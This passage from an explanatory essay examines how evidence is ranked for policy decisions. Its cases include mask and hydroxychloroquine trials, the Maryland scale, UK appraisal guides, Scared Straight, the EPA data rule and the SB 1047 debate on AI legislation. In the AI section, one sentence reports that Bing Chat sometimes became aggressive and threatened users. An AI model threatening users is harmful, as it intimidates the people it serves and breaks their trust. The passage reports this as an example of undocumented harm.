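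Soares-Weiser's distinction is correct, but the trials are still relevant. A passenger deciding whether to put on a mask wants to know what happens if she wears it, while a government considering a recommendation also needs to know how many people will comply. If most won't, recommending masks may achieve little even if they work well.

Reviewers who include other kinds of evidence reach more favourable conclusions. *Effectiveness of face masks for reducing transmission of SARS-CoV-2* cites a review by Chou and colleagues, which included observational studies as well as trials and found low-to-moderate-strength evidence that masks prevent Covid-19 in the community. But some observational results are too good to believe. In *Social Distancing, Mask Use, and Transmission*, a Brazilian study, people who said they wore masks when out had an 87% lower risk, a far larger reduction than either trial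 suggests. People who wear masks may be careful in other ways too, and they may not be telling the truth. In a Kenyan survey that Abaluck and colleagues mention, 88% of people claimed to wear masks in public, but observers found that only about 10% did.

### Hydroxychloroquine

The early case for hydroxychloroquine relied on inference. In the laboratory, the drug hindered the virus in infected cells. A small, non-randomized French study then reported that the virus disappeared sooner from the swabs of patients who took it. Doctors concluded that the drug would help patients recover, but nobody had tested whether it did. They had made the same kind of mistake with the heart-rhythm drugs, when they assumed that patients whose heart recordings improved would live longer.

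Even the swab result was doubtful. In a randomised trial of 30 patients, the virus had gone by day seven in 13 of the 15 who took hydroxychloroquine and 14 of the 15 who did not. The trial was far too small to show that the drug was useless, but it gave no reason to think the drug worked.

The RECOVERY trial was large enough to show whether hydroxychloroquine helped hospital patients. It enrolled 4,716 people at 176 British sites and assigned about a third of them to the drug. *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 421 of 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine (27.0%) died within 28 days, compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within that time (59.6% against 62.9%).

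Neither RECOVERY's result for deaths nor the Danish mask result was statistically significant, and their intervals happen to have the same upper limit. They support very different conclusions:

| Trial | Estimate (95% interval) | Largest benefit within the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Danish masks, odds of infection | 0.82 (0.54 to 1.23) | 46% reduction |
| RECOVERY, rate of death | 1.09 (0.97 to 1.23) | 3% reduction |

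RECOVERY therefore provides good evidence that hydroxychloroquine had no worthwhile benefit, whereas the Danish trial could not rule out a worthwhile benefit from masks. RECOVERY does not prove that the drug killed people, because the confidence interval includes no effect. Other trials support its result. *Efficacy and Safety of Hydroxychloroquine for Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* combined 13 trials with 18,540 patients and found no benefit, and serious adverse events were 24% more common on the drug.

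These trials don't show whether the drug helps people who are less ill. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* studied patients outside hospital. Seven of 190 on the drug went into hospital or died, compared with 6 of 194 on usual care. The interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.36 to 3.00, so the drug could have cut the odds by almost two thirds or tripled them. Patients on the drug reported recovering after a median of 7 days, compared with 9 on usual care, but they knew they were taking it, which may have affected what they reported.

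### Evidence and the cost of being wrong

Matthews argues that health authorities should have treated masks as they treated hydroxychloroquine. He writes that the leading American scientists who insisted on waiting for trials of the drug were proved right, but that authorities recommended masks without similar evidence. He is right about the evidence, because when he wrote in January 2021, no randomised trial had shown that masks reduced the spread of Covid-19.

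Greenhalgh's answer is mostly about the consequences of error. She credits the evidence hierarchy with saving many lives in the pandemic, because new drugs and vaccines can do serious harm and need trials first. Masks carry very little risk of serious harm and might do a lot of good across a whole population, so she thinks governments should have recommended them "just in case". The decision threshold rests on the same reasoning, which philosophers call the problem of inductive risk.

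From their trial in Bangladesh, Abaluck and colleagues estimate that a larger version of their mask programme would cost $10,000 to $52,000 for each life saved, if masks work as well as the trial suggests. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is only a one-in-five chance of that, and that otherwise masks do nothing. The expected cost per life saved is then five times as high, $50,000 to $260,000. A rich country might still consider that good value, but a poor one could probably save more lives by spending the money on something else.

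Better studies can show how well masks work, how many people will wear them and whether masks make people careless. Deciding how much discomfort is acceptable for an uncertain benefit, and whether to advise people or compel them, requires a judgment about burdens, so two people could agree on every figure in the Cochrane review and still disagree about a mandate. A mandate that keeps small children in masks all day needs a stronger justification than a railway station poster recommending masks.

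The two kinds of question were easy to confuse in the argument about airborne spread. If WHO had declared the virus airborne in March 2020, hospitals would have wanted respirators, the close-fitting masks that filter very small particles, for everyone treating Covid patients, and there were not enough. The American and European disease-control agencies acknowledged both the danger and the shortage. WHO noted in its guidance that month that they already recommended airborne precautions for all care of Covid patients, but accepted ordinary medical masks where respirators ran short.

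Some supporters of masks argued as if a good case for a cheap precaution were good evidence that it works. Greenhalgh and her colleagues reviewed laboratory studies, outbreaks, comparisons between countries and computer models, and reported that they found nothing that counted against masks. She compares this kind of review to building a dry stone wall, in which the builder picks each stone to fill a particular gap. Someone could choose only the evidence that fits in the same way, and she admits that the review did not systematically test competing explanations.

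Overstating the evidence can also make further trials seem unnecessary or unethical. *COVID-19 false dichotomies* counts only two randomised trials that tested masks against Covid-19 in the community during the pandemic. *Understanding and addressing the obstacles to a trial of face masks* describes how researchers writing in 2026 were still working out how to run one in schools. But governments could still test masks while recommending them. Bangladesh made masks compulsory in May 2020, with little enforcement in the countryside, and Abaluck and colleagues still ran their trial there by promoting masks in some villages and not in others.

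## Public policy: Britain's scale for evaluations and America's rules on open data

Governments also rank evidence for non-emergency decisions, such as whether to pay for business advice or how far to limit air pollution. A British centre that advises local councils ranks studies by their design, much as medicine does. In the United States, both Trump administrations have tried to rank studies partly by whether outsiders can obtain the data and check the results.

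### The Maryland scale

Criminologists at the University of Maryland devised the Maryland Scientific Methods Scale in the 1990s to sort studies of crime prevention. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)* describes a slightly stricter version for policies meant to help local economies:

| Level | What the evaluators compare |
|---|---|
| 1 | Participants with non-participants, or participants before and after, with no adjustment for other differences |
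| 2 | The same, but adjusting for known differences between the groups or for changes in the wider economy |
| 3 | The change among participants with the change in a similar group that did not take part |
| 4 | Groups that something close to chance has separated, such as a cut-off for eligibility |
| 5 | Groups that the evaluators formed by explicit randomisation |

Suppose a council pays for advice to small firms, and over two years the average firm in the scheme grows from 10 employees to 12. A level 1 study would attribute two jobs per firm to the scheme. If similar firms outside the scheme grew from 10 to 11.5, a level 3 study would attribute only half a job per firm to it. That estimate may still be too high, because owners who ask for advice are probably keener to expand. If the scheme takes only firms with fewer than 50 employees, a level 4 study could compare firms just below the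 limit with firms just above it, which are likely to be equally ambitious. A level 5 study would use a lottery to decide which applicants get the advice.

A study's design sets only its maximum score. Under the What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale*, a randomised trial drops to level 4 if it has one severe fault, such as losing many participants, and to level 3 if it has two or more. This avoids a weakness of the Canadian task force's 1979 levels, which gave every properly randomised trial the same rank.

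The Centre's reviews include only studies that could reach level 3 on the scale, so an evaluation without a comparison group has no influence on the findings, however careful it was. Its toolkits, which cover narrower questions about how to design a policy, also admit level 2, according to *How to use our new scoring guide*. The *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) lists two types of study that get no score, additionality studies and impact modelling. In an additionality study, researchers typically ask firms how much of their growth would have happened without the help. Firms may not know, and they have some reason to understate it.

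The Centre's review of business advice, first published in 2014, started with almost 700 evaluations and evidence reviews from Britain and other developed countries. Only 23, or about 3%, met the minimum standard. In 17 of those, advice had improved at least one outcome for the firms. The results were more consistent for sales than for employment or productivity.

Counting successes this way is fairly crude, because an evaluation that measures several outcomes has several chances to find an improvement by luck. If each of the 23 evaluations had tested five unrelated outcomes and the advice had done nothing, about three would still have reported an improvement. Seventeen did, so luck alone is a poor explanation, though evaluators may have been more willing to publish good results. The count also doesn't show whether the improvements were worth the money.

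The admitted studies were least useful on how to run the scheme, which is the question a council is most likely to ask. The reviewers suggested that intensive support might work better than a light-touch service, but they based this on one direct comparison. Some of the excluded reports probably described what advisers did and why firms dropped out. A council could learn from these, as long as it didn't treat them as evidence of how many jobs the advice created.

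### The Green Book and the Magenta Book

British ministers do not have to apply the Maryland scale when they spend money. Officials follow two other guides, one before a decision and one after it. The first, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, covers appraisal, in which officials estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each option. They must use evidence at every stage, but the Treasury accepts that this evidence is often incomplete or inconclusive. It can come from evaluations of earlier schemes, academic research, commissioned studies or comparisons with other countries.

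The Treasury has not ranked these sources. Officials must write down how a proposal is supposed to produce its results (the "theory of change"), state their assumptions and consider how strong the evidence for them is. They must also raise estimated costs and lower estimated benefits to correct for optimism bias, the tendency of people who propose projects to expect too much. Where possible, they base this correction, which is a form of weighting, on the size of the errors in earlier forecasts.

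Officials then calculate a switching value, the amount an assumption would have to change before the option stopped being good value. Suppose a training scheme costs £2 million and each extra job it creates is worth £20,000 to society, so it breaks even at 100 jobs. If a weak study predicts 300 jobs, the scheme is still worthwhile even if the study overstated the effect nearly threefold, whereas if a strong study predicts 105, a small error could turn the gain into a loss. The weak study may therefore provide a better case for spending, just as weak evidence of a severe danger can justify action under the decision threshold.

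The Treasury also warns officials against basing decisions on a single number. Its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025) rejects arbitrary thresholds for the benefit-cost ratio, which divides a project's benefits by its costs. *Supporting public service transformation* (2014), a guide for local partnerships with few analysts, describes the results of cost-benefit analysis as "a guide to decision-making not a substitute for thought".

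The second guide, the UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), covers evaluation once a policy is under way. It recommends randomised trials and similar methods where the outcomes are measurable, the policy affects many people but not everybody, and it is expected to work the same way for different groups. These methods usually give the figures that are easiest to defend, which matters when Parliament's auditors ask what the spending achieved.

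Many policies don't meet these conditions. A new railway has no obvious equivalent to compare it with, and a law that starts everywhere on the same day leaves no unaffected group. For these cases the guide recommends theory-based evaluation. Evaluators set out each step by which the policy should have worked, list other possible causes of the same result, and look for evidence that would distinguish between these explanations. For example, if a town's employment rose after a new bus route opened, they could check whether the people with new jobs travelled by bus, and whether a large employer had also moved in. Evaluators can usually judge whether the policy contributed to the result, but not by how much.

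A few evaluations don't need a comparison group. If a project pipes water to a village and villagers then spend less time fetching it, an evaluator can safely attribute the time saved to the pipe. The guide allows this only when nothing else would have changed. Medicine exempted penicillin and insulin from trials for much the same reason.

The two systems conflict over the evaluation of the UK Shared Prosperity Fund, which paid for local projects across the country. Governments do not choose places at random for this kind of funding, so the evaluators lacked a sound comparison and used theory-based methods instead. That follows the *Magenta Book*, but a study without a comparison group can't reach level 3, so a What Works review of local growth policies would have to leave it out.

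When studies conflict, the UK government tells evaluators to look for an explanation and, if necessary, more evidence. It does not tell them to defer to the higher-ranked study. Two safeguards address the worry that this flexibility lets officials find whatever they want. Departments have had to register every evaluation since April 2024, and the guide advises them to publish the plan before anyone collects results, so that nobody can search the data afterwards for a favourable result. Both safeguards also apply to theory-based evaluations.

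### Scared Straight

The strongest case for requiring a comparison group comes from a popular crime prevention programme. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who were in trouble or likely to be. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described rape and murder in prison, often exaggerating, to frighten them out of crime. A 1979 television documentary about the programme, *Scared Straight*, claimed that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards.

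More than 30 places across the United States copied the idea (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*). It was attractive because it suited voters who wanted toughness, gave prisoners something useful to do, and could be run for very little money. One version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per child.

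The film's figure was almost worthless as evidence. Suppose police would normally arrest a quarter of such teenagers within a year. At a steady rate, they would arrest about 7% in three months, which is one or two out of 17, so the film's result is what we would expect if the visit had no effect. The result would also be unsurprising if the visit had done harm. If the visit raised the odds of arrest by two thirds, the chance of seeing no more than one arrest among the 17 would still be about 42%, compared with 67% if it had no effect.

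Researchers had better evidence before the film. The earliest of the nine trials that Petrosino and colleagues found dates from 1967, and two more were reported in 1979. Each trial compared teenagers who visited a prison with similar teenagers who did not, assigning them at random or by a near-random method such as taking alternate names. A trial of the New Jersey programme itself, published in 1982, found that the visitors were more likely to be arrested. In a preliminary review in 2000, Petrosino and colleagues compared the raw results and found that the programmes had generally raised offending, by between 1 and 28 percentage points.

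The nine trials were small, with 946 teenagers in total, almost all of them boys, according to Cochrane, which also published the full review. The abstract of *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* gives a combined odds ratio of 1.68, with a 95% interval from 1.10 to 2.58. If 30 in 100 teenagers would have offended anyway, this means about 42 in 100 would after a prison visit, though the true figure could be as low as 32 or as high as 52. The size of the harm is very uncertain, but the evidence is hard to reconcile with the 80% to 94% success rates in the film.

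A ranking of methods would have placed the trials above the film. But most of the benefit comes from reaching level 3, which requires a reasonable comparison group. Such a group would have shown that most teenagers in trouble stay out of court for three months even without visiting a prison. Randomisation matters more for proving that the visits did harm, because supporters could otherwise reply that courts had sent the worst children to the prison.

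The trials did not stop the programmes. In 1997 a University of Maryland report on more than 500 crime prevention evaluations, the project for which the criminologists had built their scale, listed Scared Straight among the programmes that don't work. In 2003, a year after the full review first appeared, the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to arrange prison tours for pupils at risk of crime. A later television series by the original film's producer became the most popular show in its channel's history. Correct ratings of the evidence were of little use when decision-makers had no obligation to consult them.

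### Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie object that a high score on a scale like Maryland's means only that evaluators can be confident a policy worked where they studied it. A government thinking of copying the policy needs to know whether it will work somewhere else, and no improvement to the original study can establish that.

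Their main example is a World Bank-funded nutrition project that began in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu in 1980. Staff taught mothers how to feed young children and gave extra food to children who were not growing properly. Malnutrition fell, and the project got much of the credit. In the 1990s the Bank supported a similar project in Bangladesh, where evaluators later found little or no effect on children's nutrition.

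Cartwright and Hardie trace the failure to differences between households. The project depended on mothers deciding what their children ate. But in many Bangladeshi families, men did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran the kitchen, so staff were teaching mothers who couldn't act on the lesson. Some of the extra food went to other members of the family or replaced meals the child would have eaten at home.

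Such differences can compound quickly. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that in the first location 90% of the mothers who receive the lessons control the children's meals, and 80% of the extra food adds to what the children eat instead of replacing other food. If the project helps only where both conditions hold, and the two are independent, it helps 72% of the children. If the figures in the second location are 30% and 50%, it helps 15%. This could happen even if staff delivered the same lessons and food in both locations, and a perfect randomised trial in the first would not have revealed the problem.

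Cartwright and Hardie therefore want policymakers to ask what part the policy played in the original success, whether it could play the same part in the new place, and what other conditions, which they call support factors, it would need there. In Bangladesh, teaching the mothers-in-law as well might have solved the problem.

Answering these questions takes the kind of mechanistic reasoning that misled the doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide. Anyone who dislikes a result can also argue that a new place is different. An Illinois official could have said that Chicago's teenagers were different from those in the trials, and Petrosino and colleagues concede that past research can't guarantee what will happen in a new setting.

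One protection is to repeat the test in different places. The nine prison-visit trials took place in several American states over about 25 years. The programmes ranged from shouting to discussion, and the results were broadly in the same direction. Chicago is therefore much less likely to be an exception, though the trials are weaker evidence about Norway or Australia, which have run programmes of their own. The *Magenta Book* recommends either testing a policy in a broad range of settings or working out how it produced its effect, and it warns that a trial result alone does not show whether the effect would recur elsewhere.

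The Maryland scale has no level for any of this. The What Works Centre deals with it separately and rather bluntly, by considering only studies from the UK and other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This would have kept a British council from copying Tamil Nadu, but not from copying a scheme that succeeded in Texas because most people there had cars.

### The EPA and the Six Cities study

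American officials have disagreed over a different kind of ranking, in which a study counts for more if outsiders can check it. On 6 January 2021, two weeks before the first Trump administration ended, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a rule on the dose-response data it uses to set pollution limits. These data show how the harm from a substance changes with exposure. The agency would give greater consideration to studies whose data were available for independent validation. The EPA's administrator could exempt particular studies, and data could count as available even if only approved researchers had access.

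Supporters of the rule argued that pollution limits can cost companies billions of dollars, and that those who pay should be able to check the research behind them. Scientists had also found that many published results in psychology and medicine didn't hold up when someone repeated the work, so a regulator takes a real risk by relying on figures that nobody outside the original team has seen.

Everyone involved knew the argument was about the Six Cities study, which Dockery and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. They followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other differences, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The study became part of the basis for federal limits on fine particles, and industry groups and their allies in Congress demanded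 its data for years.

The researchers refused to publish the records because they had promised the participants confidentiality. Deleting the names would not have been enough, since somebody who knows a person's town, age and date of death can often identify them. Deleting those details too would have left critics unable to check the result.

But other scientists had already checked the study. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the motor industry jointly fund, arranged for an independent team to examine the original records under a promise of confidentiality. In 2000 the team reported almost the same increase in deaths, and the result held up when they analysed the data in many other ways. The evidence had therefore been independently verified, although it was closed to the public. A rule that treats open data as a substitute for verification would mark down a study like this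 one, unless officials counted the earlier reanalysis or granted an exemption.

Access to data is also a poor guide to whether a study is right. Reanalysis can catch a miscalculation or a convenient choice of statistical model, but it can't correct for a difference between the cities that nobody recorded. The studies that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer would have been just as misleading if their data had been online. The EPA's rule could have given a badly designed study with open data more weight than a well-designed one with confidential data.

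The rule would have applied when the agency wrote new limits, including its next revision of the limits on fine particles, but it would not have cancelled existing ones. The effect could have been large because preventing early deaths accounts for most of the estimated benefit of many air pollution rules. Suppose a proposed limit costs $1 billion a year and officials estimate benefits of $3 billion from long-term health studies. If they discount those studies by half, the benefits still exceed the cost. If they discount them by three quarters, the benefits fall to $750 million, and the limit no longer passes a cost-benefit test. The rule did not set the size of the discount, so officials would have chosen it.

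The courts never decided whether this was a sensible way to judge science. The EPA had put the rule into force on the day it was published, arguing that it concerned only internal procedure. Environmental groups sued in Montana, and on 27 January Judge Brian Morris held that the rule was substantive because it determined how the agency would weigh evidence, so it could not take effect without 30 days' notice. His holding also undermined the rule's legal basis, a law that lets agencies organise their own affairs. The new Biden administration asked him to vacate the rule, and he did on 1 February.

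### The 2025 order on "gold standard science"

On 23 May 2025 President Trump extended the idea to the whole federal government with an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". The order defines such science by nine criteria. The work should be reproducible and transparent, communicate error and uncertainty, and be collaborative and interdisciplinary. Researchers should be sceptical of their own findings, frame hypotheses so that evidence could prove them false, accept negative results, submit to unbiased peer review and have no conflicts of interest.

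The order also directs agencies to publish the data and models behind influential findings where the law allows, and to weigh all the evidence. Agencies should not rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant. Each agency head names a senior appointee, who handles alleged violations and can refer staff for discipline.

Few scientists would disagree with the nine criteria, and reformers had campaigned for several of them for years. Some of the order's examples of past failures also have merit. In one, the National Marine Fisheries Service restricted lobster fishing to protect right whales, using worst-case assumptions where the evidence was uncertain. A federal appeals court ruled against the agency in 2023 because the law required its best estimate. Another is a climate scenario with very high emissions, which many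 researchers consider unlikely but others have presented as the expected future.

Within weeks, thousands of scientists signed an open letter against the order. They objected mainly that political appointees would apply it. An appointee could decide that a study was not reproducible, or that its authors were not sceptical enough, and the researcher might then face discipline. Some of the criteria also suit certain sciences better than others, since researchers cannot repeat an oil spill, or a study that followed people for 16 years, in time to inform next year's decision.

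The number of criteria makes this worse. If a sound study has a 90% chance of satisfying a reviewer on each of nine independent criteria, it has only a 39% chance of doing so on all nine. The order does not rank the criteria or specify how many a study must meet, so someone who wants to dismiss a study can usually find a criterion it fails, and someone who wants to keep it can call the failure minor. The Maryland scale is crude, but it leaves two people assessing the same study far less room to disagree.

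The White House's science office issued guidance in June 2025, and by late August agencies including the National Institutes of Health had published plans for carrying it out. The administration's own work did not always meet the standard. The day before the order, a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, released a report on childhood disease. The news site NOTUS found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version. The episode showed the value of letting outsiders check sources, and that senior officials had little to fear from the order's penalties.

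In January 2026, the EPA applied similar reasoning about uncertainty when it set new air pollution limits for gas turbines. It did not put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, although it had done so for decades. It argued that its earlier estimates had given a false sense of precision. The agency was right that a single dollar figure can hide a wide range, but it could have published the range. When the costs to industry have a dollar value and the health benefits do not, readers can easily treat the benefits as zero, which is almost certainly wrong and more precise than any estimate the agency withdrew. British officials who can't put a money value on a benefit must still describe it in the summary table that goes to ministers.

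### Who sets the ranks

Most of the people who write Britain's evaluation standards also carry out evaluations. The government's Evaluation Task Force led the 2026 revision of the *Magenta Book* with volunteers from across government and outside peer reviewers, according to the Civil Service blog's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026). The OECD's *Mobilising Evidence for Good Governance* lists separate British standards from the Early Intervention Foundation, the innovation charity Nesta and a network of aid charities, among others, so a programme with a mediocre evaluation may be able to find a standard that it passes.

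Ranking evidence by study design favours policies that are easy to test. A text message that reminds people to pay their tax can go to half of them at random, and the results come in within weeks. A regeneration scheme takes ten years and has no control group. A finance ministry that paid only for policies with level 5 evidence would favour measures like the reminder over regeneration schemes. It might also favour some places over others. Dunton (2026), in *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance*, reports that the Treasury changed the *Green Book* partly because critics thought officials' use of it benefited London and the South East. That dispute was mainly about how officials valued benefits, but an area with little past investment also has fewer evaluations to cite in its next bid.

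Ranking evidence by whether its data are open favours research that involves no private information, such as laboratory studies on rats. Researchers who study the health of real people have usually promised to keep personal data confidential, and their studies are often the most direct evidence that a product or a pollutant kills. When regulators must prove harm before they act, any rule that gives this evidence less weight helps the companies they regulate. This is one reason why demands for more proof have appealed to tobacco and fossil fuel companies.

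It is more useful to ask when a ranking was written and whether it applies to both sides than to ask who proposed it, because an interested party can still propose a good rule. The What Works Centre fixed its minimum level before its reviewers knew what the studies of business advice would show, and it applies that level equally to studies that find a scheme useless and studies that find it a success. The EPA first proposed its data rule in 2018, twenty-five years after the Six Cities study appeared, when the rule's supporters and opponents could already name the research that would count for less.

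## AI legislation: how much proof of harm a law should need

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent disasters that no AI model had yet caused. Supporters wanted the state to act on a prediction, while many opponents wanted evidence of harm first. The dispute widened into a debate about "evidence-based" AI policy, because some researchers thought a government that waited for evidence might never get it.

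The bill would have required developers of advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

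### What the critics wanted to see

Eight business and policy groups set the highest standard of proof in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). They called the harms "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a foundation model (a large general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots) to cause mass casualties. By that standard, a state could legislate against such an attack only after one had happened.

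Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, was less absolute. In a letter to the bill's author, Scott Wiener, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also pointed out that a developer's liability would depend on testing whether a model could cause a "critical harm", and that nobody had yet developed standard tests for this. This is a better objection than the absence of casualties, because a company can't comply with a test that doesn't exist.

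In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom rejected waiting for a catastrophe and asked for rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He didn't define the phrase, but presumably meant evidence of what models could do and how fast that was changing. His objection that the bill selected models by their size and cost also relied on a prediction, that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied, in a statement on the California State Senate website, that leading AI experts had helped write the bill, and he rejected any suggestion that it had no empirical basis.

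The opponents did not hold their own predictions to the same standard. NetChoice and its allies called the damage to California's economy "all too real" before the bill had become law or caused any damage. Lofgren had one example, Meta's decision to withhold some advanced models from Europe because of European rules. WHO had also applied uneven standards of evidence in its early advice on masks.

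People who demand evidence of harm also disagree about which harms already have evidence. Lofgren treated discrimination by AI as an established problem. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford centre on technology and geopolitics, said there was no "massive evidence" of it and called regulating it a solution in search of a problem.

Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers proposed a more careful standard in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy", but didn't say exactly which laws that covered. They also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing technology allows. For example, a chatbot that explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium adds little risk if a search engine finds the same instructions in a minute. The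 researchers did not ask governments to wait before taking less committal measures. They called for an early warning system with reports of misuse after release, and suggested that a registry of capable models might help.

### Why the evidence may not arrive

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) cite both Helberg's remark and the September statement in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, the best-known reply to the critics. They argue that lawmakers who rely on existing evidence will systematically neglect some risks because of how that evidence is produced.

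AI companies hold much of the evidence of harm. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, which sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but Microsoft had little to gain by writing one.

Even researchers with full access can measure some harms more easily than others. They can check whether a model makes openly hostile statements about a group and train it to stop, but the subtler associations that remain are harder to find. Casper and colleagues cite a study of harmlessness tests in which many of the tests mainly reflected a model's general ability. Such tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are meant to measure. A lawmaker who saw rising scores on them could mistake gains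 in capability for gains in safety.

An unprecedented danger leaves no record of harm until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and this record helped engineers discount warnings. Nine successes were weak evidence of safety, because if one flight in ten ended in disaster, nine safe flights in a row would still occur 39% of the time.

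Researchers' interests may also affect what they study. In 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019, the authors appealed to technical performance far more often than to users' rights or ethical principles. Casper and colleagues add that most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or taken their money at some point. They also found that five of the seventeen researchers behind the September statement had business affiliations that it did not list, including a vice-presidency at Meta. These affiliations should have been disclosed, but they don't make the statement's argument wrong. Bias can also go in the other direction, since a safety researcher may find it easier to publish an alarming result than a dull one.

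The most damaging pressure against documenting risks may come from lawyers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about what engineers write down. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible flaw, an opposing lawyer may later use the email in court. Even an unverified warning is therefore a liability, which gives the company a reason to discourage others. If a legislature waits for documents showing danger but doesn't require anyone to write them, its decision could be delayed for a long time.

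### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the ozone layer

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for evidence to delay rules they didn't want. To show how familiar the language is, they present three unsigned quotations and ask readers to guess the subject of each. The first is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The second is from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer opposing action on climate change. The third is from a letter about SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress.

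The resemblance is striking but proves little. A company facing an expensive rule will probably ask for more evidence whether its product is deadly or harmless, so the request is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). Lofgren also differs from the other two. She used almost the same words, "current evidence suggests otherwise", in her earlier letter to Wiener, but about the narrower question of whether the risks of freely available models justified restricting them. She cited a recent government review that advised monitoring them instead. She also supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers, which would have produced more evidence.

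The tobacco case also differs because tobacco companies were disputing deaths that had already happened, while the critics of SB 1047 were disputing deaths that might happen one day. By 1965 there was a great deal of evidence against cigarettes, and the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Almost all the evidence about people was observational, because nobody could assign them to smoke for 30 years, so a rule admitting only randomised trials would have excluded it.

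The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues mention more briefly, is a closer precedent for AI. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned the gases from most spray cans in 1978, seven years before British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The prediction gave people a reason to look for the damage and to prevent it. But chemists could test the main reactions in a laboratory, and nobody can yet run comparable tests for most predictions of AI catastrophe.

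All of these warnings were right, which is why people remember them. We can learn from them how people deny a real danger, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. A fair sample would also include false alarms, such as the studies that linked coffee to pancreatic cancer.

### Rules that produce evidence

The stronger part of the argument rests on a distinction Casper and colleagues draw between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food law, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these can supply the missing evidence.

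SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Lofgren objected that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time. Casper and colleagues propose only that developers document whether they have a shutdown procedure and what it is. Entrepreneurs could accept that requirement, and it would give the state information it now lacks.

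This is one of 15 goals they set for legislators:

| Goals | What they would produce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute for AI | Independent research and tests | Public money and scarce experts |
| Registering models; documenting their intended behaviour, computing power, security, shutdown procedures and plans to reduce risk | Records of what developers have built and which precautions they claim to take | Staff time, and some risk of leaks |
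| Internal and independent risk assessments | Test results, some of them from outsiders | Fees, delays and access to confidential systems |
| Monitoring after release, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | Observations from actual use and warnings from staff | Time spent on false alarms |
| Making the documents available and letting courts compare them with those of other developers | A check on whether the records are honest | More lawsuits |
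| Labels on AI-generated content | A way to trace fakes | Changes to many products |

None of the goals depends on prior proof of harm, since each would produce information even if AI proved safe. Some would burden companies more than others. Registering a model takes a few forms, while an independent assessment can delay a release. If courts may compare companies' safety records, a small company could lose a lawsuit for failing to match a rich one. Labels differ from the other goals because they change the product itself and reveal little about what a model might do.

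Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to carry out even the heaviest duties, such as risk assessments. Those promises show that the largest developers can afford these duties, but not that a university laboratory could. A law can exempt small developers by applying only above a certain development cost or amount of computing power. Newsom was right that these thresholds are poor measures of danger, but when a process law covers the wrong company, the usual result is some unnecessary paperwork.

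Laws can differ in cost by more than people plausibly disagree about the risk. Suppose a reporting law costs the industry $20 million a year and would prevent half of all AI accidents that each do $10 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the chance of such an accident without the law is above 0.4% a year. A licensing law that prevents the same accidents but costs $2 billion a year pays for itself only if that chance is above 40%. These figures are invented, but they show why someone who puts the risk at 5% a year could support the first law and reject the second.

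In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared how far seven jurisdictions had adopted the 15 goals. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine and partly adopted another five. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted only one, a government institute.

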